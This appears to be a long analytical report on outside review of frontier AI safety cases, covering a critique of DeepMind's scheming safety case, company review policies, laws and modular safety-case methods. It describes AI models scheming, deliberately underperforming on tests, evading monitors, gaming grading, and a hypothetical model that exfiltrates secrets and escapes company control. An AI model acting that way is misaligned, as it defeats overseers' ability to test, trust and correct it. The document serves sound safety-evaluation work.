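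DeepMind had already listed some of these doubts, but it didn't estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers suggested lowering the level of stealth that counts as dangerous, or showing that oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of people. They also suggested limiting the claim to a setting with specific oversight mechanisms and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those are missing. This last option seems the most practical, since someone could then be asked to check that the mechanisms are running.

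A specialist hired to measure Gemini's stealth would have had little reason to raise any of this. They could have measured it perfectly and compared it with the level DeepMind specified without asking whether a less stealthy model could also do severe harm.

### What the tests measured

Nine of the eleven awareness tests measure much the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Gemini 3 Pro's later score of 3 out of 11 is hard to interpret because the model could have shown all three abilities or only solved three configuration tasks.

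The awareness tests also mostly take place in a single session, while a model used inside Google might learn about its surroundings gradually from stored memory, documents and employees' instructions. A model could fail the tests for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as giving up too early or using tools badly.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One asks the model to cover its tracks, and the other asks it to get forbidden content past an active monitor. They judged two other tests weak evidence against the claim. Overall, they found moderate support for the view that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the view that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

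Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem here, because half of what the tests measure is the awareness a model would need to recognise a test. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility, but according to Barrett and colleagues it neither took measures against it nor argued that it could be ruled out. DeepMind could therefore treat the failures as real only by assuming part of what the tests were supposed to show.

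The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests could never be enough by themselves. They say safety-critical industries typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To show a probability that low by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. No AI developer is close to this standard, so it is not much use for deciding whether to release a model. It is more useful as a reason to add other kinds of evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings and experience of how it behaves in use.

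### Which concerns a specialist would have met

The table lists the reviewers' main concerns. The right-hand column is a judgement about someone hired to test only stealth or only situational awareness.

| Concern | Assumption it affects | Would the specialist have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Something else deals with the other routes to harm | No |
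| "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google | The model can reach only a limited set of systems | No |
| DeepMind does not describe the full system, with its tools and memory | The tested model can stand for what employees use | Partly, since the specialist would know only the test set-up |
| One ability might be enough for severe harm | A dangerous model needs both | No |
| The cited papers do not show that "basic" awareness is the right threshold | The tests look for the level that matters | Only by asking where the threshold came from |
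| Oversight is undefined and may be weaker for AI | Models get at least as much oversight as people | No |
| The tests overlap and the human scores are noisy | The tests are a fair stand-in for the abilities | Yes |
| The model may have failed on purpose | It was trying | Yes |
| Nothing measurable determines when the safety case expires | The next models will also lack the abilities | Partly, by seeing scores rise |
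| DeepMind does not show how it controls changes or protects its test software | The results are sound and apply to the version in use | Partly, for the software the specialist used |
| DeepMind does not estimate the risk from the doubts it lists | Those doubts are small enough to accept | No |

The possible harm depends heavily on how widely Google uses the model internally. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and a large cloud business. A model that could change code across all of these would have many more chances to cause serious damage than one used by a few research teams.

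DeepMind cited a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues as evidence of expert consensus on situational awareness. The reviewers thought these works support the idea that a scheming model needs some situational awareness, but don't specify how much. Ngo and colleagues also discuss ways a misaligned model could go wrong without any situational awareness.

The concern about expiry matters because DeepMind, like other developers, had commercial reasons to build many of the abilities that the safety case needs a model to lack. An assistant is more useful if it understands its setting, plans well and can tell what people are thinking.

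### If the claim had covered only scheming

DeepMind could have answered several objections by limiting its main claim to severe harm caused by scheming. After DeepMind's clarification, the reviewers believed it had chosen the broader wording on purpose, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the poorly supported claim about oversight even more important, because the broad conclusion depends on it directly.

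Barrett and colleagues also described ways for a model to cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests a model in a sandbox that has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model finds passwords and other sensitive material, sends some of it out, and sets itself up outside the company's control. The reviewers considered both abilities helpful here but not necessary.

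The reviewers published this in April 2026, three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in cyber tests. Those incidents were less severe than the scenario, but several also began with an unintended internet connection. Even a sound argument that a model cannot scheme would not have protected against that mistake. DeepMind may have dealt with such accidents in other work, but the reviewers could not tell from the safety case whether it was meant to cover them.

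A narrower claim would not resolve the doubts about oversight and the tests. A scheming model might still need less stealth than DeepMind supposed, and a model that failed a test might still have failed it on purpose.

### Recommendations for reviewers and developers

The reviewers recommend first establishing what decision the safety case supports, what system it describes and where people will use it. Each review team member should form their own view before the group meets. The team should also list possible routes to harm before reading the developer's list, because reading someone else's list makes it harder to think of what is missing.

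They advise reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which counters the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. One technique is the counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett's team wrote three, one each on the tests, human oversight, and the lack of evidence about DeepMind's procedures.

Barrett and colleagues ask a good deal of developers too:

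- State the decision, the model version, the setting and the assumptions, along with the evidence that would overturn the conclusion and the changes that would make it invalid.
- Describe the tests in full, including the tools, the thresholds, the human comparisons and any measures against deliberate underperformance.
- Provide a log of known hazards and an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards.
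- Say which parts of the argument are weakest.
- Show reviewers sample logs, monitor outputs and near misses, and evidence that controls "were actually applied in the setting the case is about".
- If evidence has to stay confidential, say that it exists and what it supports, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

The request for evidence that controls were applied might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, if the reviewer had known to ask about the contractor platforms.

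The reviewers also want the company, not individual employees, to be the named author of a safety case used for a release decision. The company takes responsibility for the release, and people find it easier to criticise an organisation's work than a colleague's.

The team's members noticed many of the problems when they first read the safety case separately, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. If the team had been in closer contact with the developer, it might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents before going further. A developer could get much of this benefit from a short first review that checks only the scope and structure of the argument.

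### What the reviewers could not find out

The team had six members, each working about one day a week for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case. The team could not run Gemini 2.5 Pro or see how DeepMind oversaw it. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the published review includes no reply from the company. The reviewers could establish that the paper lacked a description of oversight, but not whether the oversight was inadequate.

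The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standards of a release decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind called this approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. If the safety case was mainly a research paper, it is not surprising that it lacks a hazard log. Some of the complaints about its structure also arise because DeepMind did not follow the conventions of the reviewers' preferred method. The complaints about oversight and the tests do not depend on those conventions.

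The review, dated April 2026, also came too late to affect the decisions this safety case might have supported. DeepMind had limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, so it had probably lapsed by about September 2025. The review could still help DeepMind write a better safety case next time.

### What Google changed

In November 2025, before the review, Google repeated the argument in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It again called the approach exploratory and said that it had no explicit criteria for accepting risk on this basis. Yet it used the argument to discount outside testers' finding that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that the deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

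The evidence behind that reply also relied on an interface assumption. Google had run the stealth and awareness tests on a similar earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and it expected the final version to perform about the same because its general checks had found no material change in ability. The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* notes that Google reported gains in this area for the next version without giving details, and said the model was too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

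Google changed the argument's role in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which is dated six days before the review. DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review by then, but the framework doesn't attribute the change to it. Stealth and situational awareness now define a "Tracked Capability Level", a threshold for risks that are significant but not necessarily severe. Google still treats a model as acceptable if it is below this and every other threshold. If a model is above this threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, considering the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's abilities.

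This partly answers one of the reviewers' early doubts, that DeepMind had considered what the model could do but not what it was inclined to do. It also lets Google accept a model that has both abilities if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. Making that judgment is close to answering the question DeepMind avoided in 2025 because it was so hard. Google requires a safety case only at its higher "Critical" levels, so a model could gain the abilities that the 2025 argument ruled out without Google having to write a new safety case for outsiders to examine.

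Researchers have begun testing for such tendencies. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks that gave three Gemini models a chance to sabotage the code, sometimes after the model was given a hidden goal. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on monitoring the model and on whether it recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in the assessment of weapons risks. Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness, so tests of tendencies are likely to be least informative for models above Google's new threshold.

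## Who decides what an outside reviewer may check

Barrett and colleagues could examine every step of DeepMind's argument because it was published, but they could not run the model or see how DeepMind supervised it. A reviewer who wants to do either needs an agreement with the developer. The developer can then decide which questions the review covers, how long it lasts and what material the reviewer sees, and often has a say in what the reviewer publishes. Company policies and laws limit this discretion, though less than readers might expect from the growing number of published reviews.

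### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the employee in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

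Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, based on whether it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, larger scale and better methods normally multiply a model's effective compute by 9 in a year. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one and multiply effective compute by 81.

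In November, METR estimated a closely related quantity at about 2. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and if she is right, the next heavily redacted risk report must have a full external review. Anthropic had not reached that conclusion in August, so the policy did not require METR's reviews of the August report. Anthropic deserves credit for agreeing to them, but it was free to decline.

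Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, Anthropic has promised to carry out an external review of all or part of a risk report whenever the Trust asks, whether or not any threshold has been reached. According to thezvi, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. The Trust can ask for a private review instead of a public one, so outsiders might never hear about a request.

The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Under the policy, reviewers need to understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies.

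Even a full review does not require anyone to judge the whole argument. Anthropic must show every section to at least one outsider, but version 3.4 clarifies that different reviewers may take different sections. The links between sections may therefore go unchecked. In the February report, for example, one section's definition of serious sabotage relies on the size of the catastrophe in another.

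Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They also judge the redactions, and say where they disagree with the report and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Anthropic does not ask them to confirm that the safeguards work as described, and promises them only the report and some time for follow-up questions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive will usually have approved it by then, though Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

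OpenAI and Google promise less. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework commits the company to outside tests if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants them and suitable testers are available. It separates tests of capabilities from attacks on safeguards, and OpenAI divided the work on GPT-5 the same way. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence. Google's April 2026 framework also leaves outside involvement to the company's judgement. It requires Google to write a safety case at its Critical levels but doesn't require anyone outside the company to read it.

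| Framework | When outside review is compulsory | What the outsider examines | Who chooses the outsider | Must one outsider judge the whole argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or the Trust asks | The report's information, reasoning, claims and redactions | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | No, though every section needs a reviewer in a full review |
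| OpenAI, April 2025 | When OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available | Capabilities or safeguards | OpenAI | No |
| Google, April 2026 | No fixed trigger | Whatever Google asks about | Google | No |

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

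The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks they already understand, or if they search early and cannot find anyone suitable. The company chooses the evaluators, whose task is to test the model. The whole safety argument goes to the Commission's AI Office, in a report that must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Officials there can read all the sections together, which specialist testers cannot do, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. However, the code does not require the AI Office to approve the argument before the model is released.

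California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could meet this last requirement by reporting that none were.

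Disclosure still gives developers some reason to be truthful, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it does little about an honest mistake that nobody checked.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In its amended form, it closely follows the Californian law. Like that law, it requires companies to disclose any outside involvement but does not require them to have any.

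| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside review or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that signed | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Disclosure only |

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised the US government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That promise leaves open what the evaluators will examine.

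Anthropic's promise of external review is also voluntary. The company responds to laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so a regulator enforcing those documents would not necessarily enforce the review provisions described above.

### Contracts, redactions and vetoes

The contract between a developer and a reviewer often matters more than the published policy. A confidentiality clause bars the reviewer from revealing secrets, a right of redaction lets the developer remove passages from the review, and a veto lets the developer block publication. METR worked under several combinations of these terms in 2026.

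| METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Redact | METR stated that no other redacted information mattered to its conclusions, except where it said so |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
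| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, published 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes |
| Automated R&D at Anthropic, published 5 November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The first row describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that looked at one kind of risk across four companies.

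A developer can hide more by vetoing a review than by redacting it. If the reviewer may say that the developer removed something, readers know that evidence is missing. In November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret. If a developer vetoes a review, readers may never learn that the review took place. Anthropic left the October review almost untouched, but the public can see how a developer handled its veto only in cases like this, where the developer let the review be published.

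Those October terms were also stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The terms probably differed because the policy's terms cover only the full reviews it describes, and Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They expected different terms to govern METR's future work.

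Anthropic had announced some of the changes five days earlier, on 15 October. It was starting to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But Anthropic could still remove much of the evidence behind those conclusions, as it did in November.

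Employee-like access could let an outside reviewer check much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company, watch models during training and talk directly to staff. These evaluators could see what a grader receives while there is still time to correct it, which METR could not do when it asked about training pressure in 2025. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

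Money is another concern. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. The arrangement doesn't obviously break the policy's conflict-of-interest rules, since those apply to external reviewers of risk reports and Accenture's main task is testing models. But a firm with that much business at stake would be a poor choice to review the whole argument. METR, by contrast, took no payment for its autumn investigation.

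Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. Both companies' plans have met with doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's AISI

A developer can also refuse access to a particular tester. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model before release, although it had given access to similar organisations in the US. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. The decision raised fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

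Two events that summer may have made Anthropic more cautious. In June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of the previous model, Mythos 5. The incident in AISI's own cyber test followed in July, and Anthropic then temporarily paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models.

Either would be an understandable reason to delay a test, but excluding AISI could leave jailbreaks undiscovered, given its record of finding new ones. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a test. METR did assess Mythos 5.1, but it specialises in the risk that models pursue their own aims and cannot easily replace a government team that specialises in attacks on safeguards.

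### The case for narrow scopes

The need for specialized expertise is a strong reason to keep reviews narrow, so developers who do so are not necessarily just protecting themselves. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory, and fewer still also know how reinforcement learning can distort a model's reasoning. A team asked to cover everything might do its weakest work where mistakes are most dangerous. It might also hesitate to admit what it didn't know, whereas a virologist hired to check virology questions has no need to pretend to know about network security.

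Secrecy is also a good reason to limit what reviewers see. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A full account of how the filters work, which attacks have succeeded and which biological tasks a model does well would be very useful to an attacker. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and reviewers often work for several rival developers. Anthropic applies the same caution to its own staff. Until July, it promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with everyone who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees.

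Broad reviews also take a lot of staff time. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, and focused on one of the three threats in the August report. Examining all three in the same depth would take about 80 person-weeks. Finishing within the 30 days that Anthropic's policy allows would require around 19 people working full time. An ordinary review would probably need fewer, because METR was also making its own measurements, but even half that number would be a large team in such a young field. A developer that waited for the result before every release would either release models far less often or pressure the reviewers to hurry.

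Perhaps the best argument for narrow scopes is that they produce clear answers. If a tester reports that an attack got past a filter in 12 of 100 attempts, another tester can repeat the attempts to check that result. A verdict that the overall risk is "low" is much harder to prove wrong, and readers have to rely more on the reviewer's judgement. A narrow finding is also harder to present as approval of the company as a whole.

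Cotra (2026) raises a more general version of this concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Writing in a personal capacity, she supports having outsiders evaluate safety cases and audit companies' policies, but worries that people are talking about verification too soon. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, because good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that the field can develop standards instead of relying on judgements that outsiders cannot examine.

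Cotra's argument counts against secrecy as much as against broad audits. If every reviewer's evidence and judgement stay private, other researchers cannot learn which methods work. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had this problem.

The other arguments for narrow scopes justify dividing the work among specialists, but they don't explain why so many simple checks were never done. Sending one forbidden prompt through a contractor platform or loading a web page from inside a test environment takes no rare skill. Both checks would have taken minutes and revealed few secrets. If 200 employees can read an unredacted report, showing it to a few more people under a strict contract probably adds little risk of a leak.

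Reviewers also lack time partly because of the schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. A team of six full-time evaluators, the size of METR's, could put in 78 person-weeks over three months, which is almost enough to examine all three threats at the depth of the autumn investigation, but it could not do this in the 30 days after a report arrives. Reviewers who work inside a company all year could therefore cover much more than the same people called in at the end.

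### Following the policy and being right about the risk

Outsiders can also check whether a company follows its own policy. According to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, these reviews can make companies keep their promises more reliably and give outsiders some assurance that they have. The reviews also cost money, create security risks and can embarrass the company. The paper sets out options for who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect decisions and when the review happens.

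Anthropic has promised to commission a review of this kind about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, disclosed each redaction, briefed the Trust and gave staff an anonymous way to report violations. This is useful to know, and some of these practices help other people find mistakes. But Anthropic could have followed all of them during the eleven months when its biological filters did not run on contractor traffic.

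A compliance reviewer would not have found that gap from the policy's wording alone. For known biological weapons, the policy uses the same wording about "product surfaces" and stolen weights as Anthropic's February report. It mentions contractors, and internal tools less restricted than the products, only under a more advanced threshold, automated AI research.

A rule can also rest on an assumption that is already wrong when the company adopts it. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the list of people its security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of users reaching unprotected models, and that this was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That same month it launched its filters without covering the contractor platforms, so contractors could reach an unprotected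 model without a jailbreak or a theft. A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic's security met the new standard without testing the reasoning behind it.

Breaking a rule does not always make a model more dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late. It had delayed them to draw out the model's abilities better, so the breach had probably improved the evidence. Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which was potentially more serious because a model that seems weak in such a test may be stronger in use. It judged the resulting risk low.

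Anthropic also found that it could not confidently follow its policy's rule on safety buffers. The rule called for a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests would stay below the danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to show this, and it said its techniques could not reliably predict such a buffer. It replaced the fixed number with a more general requirement, which reflected the limits of the tests more accurately and also made compliance easier. The change left open how much larger a model could safely become before the next round of tests.

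Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks could encourage more changes of this kind. Under SB 53, a company risks a penalty if it falls short of a commitment it has published, but it is harder to show that it has fallen short if it promised only "appropriate" measures. The EU's code reduces the problem somewhat by asking signatories to assess whether their frameworks are adequate as well as whether they have followed them, but the companies make these assessments themselves.

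A compliance review can test an assumption if the company has made it a specific commitment. If Anthropic had committed in its policy to running the filters on every route by which people outside the company reach its models, a reviewer would have needed a list of those routes and evidence from each one. A complete list would have included the contractor platforms, and a reviewer with access to the company's billing records or network logs could have checked whether the list was complete.

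## Methods for giving every assumption a checker

A compliance reviewer could have checked Anthropic's filters against a complete list of routes to its models, but only after someone noticed that the company's argument depended on such a list. Safety engineers have a method for finding these dependencies, which they developed for aircraft, where different teams argue for the safety of different parts and someone has to decide whether the arguments fit together.

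### Safety cases in modules

Tim Kelly, the University of York specialist whom Haddon-Cave cited on the Nimrod, set out the method in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (2001). Aircraft makers wanted to run several functions on shared computers and move or replace them during an aircraft's life. The usual safety case covered one fixed design, so a change could force engineers to re-examine the whole case. Kelly proposed dividing it into modules that engineers could write, review and replace separately.

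Engineers often draw such cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation from the early 1990s. Claims go in rectangles, references to evidence go in circles, and arrows show what supports what. Assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the claim has no support in the diagram.

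Whoever writes a module also publishes an interface that lists the claims the module establishes and the claims it needs from other modules, with the relevant evidence, context and assumptions. Kelly compares this to software engineering, where programmers specify what a component relies on and what it guarantees in return. Someone who reviews only one module has checked that its guarantees follow from what it relies on, but not that what it relies on is true.

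In Kelly's example, a system has three functions, and the argument at the top of the safety case needs four claims from elsewhere.

| Claim the top-level argument needs | Module that supports it |
|---|---|
| Function A is acceptably safe | Function A argument |
| Function B is acceptably safe | Function B argument |
| All the functions are independent | Independence argument |
| Function C is acceptably safe | None |

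The reviewers of functions A and B could do excellent work and never learn that function C had no argument. Anyone who compares the list of needs with the list of guarantees will immediately see that the entry for C is empty.

### Contracts between the parts

Engineers record how modules fit together in a contract, which can be a simple table. It gives each claim, the module that needs it, and the module that supplies it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends four steps:

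1. Match each claim that needs support with a claim that another module establishes.
2. Check that the two modules mean the same thing in the same setting. If one needs a property to hold seven days a week and the other establishes it for Monday to Friday, the contract is invalid, however good the evidence for weekdays.
3. Check that everything one module cites from another is really there.
4. Check that the matched claims are together enough.

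QinetiQ skipped the third step on the Nimrod when it relied on BAE's reports without reading them.

The same procedure works on the opening AI example, in which a developer defends a model against misuse for biological weapons. Suppose the teams responsible for three of the model's protections each wrote an interface.

| Part | What it relies on | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | All requests from outside the company pass through the filters; a banned user needs two weeks to return | A skilled attacker needs at least six weeks to get a harmful answer |
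| Accounts | The filters flag people who keep asking for dangerous help | A banned user needs two weeks to return |
| Security of the weights | Employees follow the rules on access | No outsider can copy the model |

The filter team needs banned users to stay away for two weeks, and the account team guarantees this. The guarantee fails the second step if the account team tested only consumer accounts and attackers can also open business ones. The account team needs the filters to flag persistent users, but the filter team guarantees only a delay. Nobody guarantees that employees follow the rules or that all outside requests reach the filters. The developer can find these two unowned assumptions without running a test.

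A contract would also have helped Anthropic and Irregular with their cyber tests. If they had filled in a table with a row for "no route to the internet", they would have had to name a company in the last column or leave it blank.

Teams can also support each other's claims in a circle, which GSN forbids. For example, the filter team might say that missed attacks matter little because the company bans persistent attackers, while the account team says it bans everyone the filters flag. An attack the filters miss raises no flag, so it doesn't lead to a ban. The combined argument could still work, since most attackers fail many times before they succeed, but someone has to show that the failed attempts raise flags.

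### What a contract can miss

Matching only works on needs that someone has written down. Kelly's example of the danger is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused Ariane 4 software that worked only below a certain horizontal speed. The new rocket exceeded that speed, and its first flight ended in an explosion in 1996. A team may not notice a condition it has always worked under. Anthropic's filter team, for example, might have left "all requests pass through the filters" off its list because it seemed too obvious to mention.

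Kelly admits that the consistency check is easy to describe and hard to carry out. Engineers may treat two components as independent in one module's evidence, while a diagram in another module shows that they are connected. Checklists of known errors, such as mismatched units, help somewhat. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns of subtler errors, such as a test computer that runs at a different speed from the product's. The closest equivalent in AI may be a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Both teams could describe the setting accurately and still not know that the difference matters.

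Some safety engineers think that dividing an AI safety case is a mistake. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of a model's development affect one another. They think a safety case is valuable because it lets people evaluate a system as a whole. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they pass tests at the end.

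Kelly anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that nobody should expect a sound argument from simply joining the arguments for individual parts, and that combinations and interactions need their own modules. In the AI example, someone would have to write a fourth module on how filters, accounts and security work together, and someone else would have to review it. This answers the objection if the developer assigns that module to a capable team, but Feakins and colleagues are right if the developer gives specialists the interesting parts and leaves the interactions to whoever has time.

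Modules do make it easier to keep details secret. A team can publish a narrower interface that leaves out the details of its argument, as long as it includes all the context relevant to each claim it publishes. The people who test accounts then don't need to know how the filters work, but they do need to know which traffic the filters cover. If the developer redacts that information, they can't carry out the second step.

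### A register of assumptions

A contract shows where support is missing at one point in time. To keep track afterwards, a developer can keep a register of every assumption the safety case depends on, naming who must check each one. The register below is for the same invented case, shortly before release.

| Assumption | Claims that need it | Checker | Access required | Last checked | What triggers a recheck |
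|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outside requests pass through the filters | Filters delay attackers; the company can ban them | None | Request counts from before the filters; a list of every route to the model | Never | A new route, vendor or internal setting |
| The released model behaves like the tested one | Every claim based on tests | Evaluation company | Both versions | 3 March | More training, or new instructions to the model |
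| The model was trying in the tests | It cannot guide a novice through the hardest steps | A second evaluator | Its written reasoning; training records | 20 February | A new training run |
| No grader saw the model's reasoning | The model was trying; monitors can read its intentions | The developer's training team | The graders' inputs | 1 February | A new grader or training task |
| Banned users need two weeks to return | Filters delay attackers | Account testers | Consumer and business accounts | 10 February | A new type of account |
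| The list of routes to harm is complete | The overall conclusion | Lead reviewer | The whole safety case | 5 March | An incident anywhere that used an unlisted route |

The entry with no checker should delay the release. The fourth entry also needs attention because its checker is a team that works for the developer, and the evaluator's finding that the model was trying depends on that team's check. OpenAI's answers to METR's assurance checklist had a similar role in the GPT-5 tests.

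A register can be short. Reviewers can use its second column to decide where to begin, because an assumption that supports the overall conclusion deserves attention before one that supports a minor claim. A developer could also require the checker to name the records or systems examined before an entry counts as closed.

The last column is probably the hardest to make work, because an engineer who connects a new vendor platform may never have heard of the register. The developer can build the trigger into its ordinary procedures, so that a request for a new platform automatically notifies the checker and is held until the checker answers. For written arguments, the Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests that an author who changes the scope of a published claim may need to give it a new identifier, so that nobody keeps relying on the old version by mistake.

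Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming that everything is fine. A register could easily become the same kind of exercise. People like to see a table with no blanks, and a manager can fill the checker column in an afternoon with the names of people who lack the time or access to check anything. The access column gives some protection, since an outsider can ask a named checker whether they received what the entry calls for.

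### The arithmetic of ten assumptions

Suppose a fuller register has ten assumptions and the argument needs all of them. Reviewers have checked seven and are 99% sure of each. Nobody has checked the other three, and each has a 90% chance of being true. If the ten are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.99^7 × 0.90^3 ≈ 0.68

A reader who saw only the reviews would consider the checked seven and get 0.99^7, or about 0.93.

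The assumptions may well not be independent, since one mistaken engineer or one wrong setting could make several fail together. Even so, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, which is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.37, so the chance that all ten hold is at least 0.63. It is also at most 0.90, the chance that a given unchecked assumption holds.

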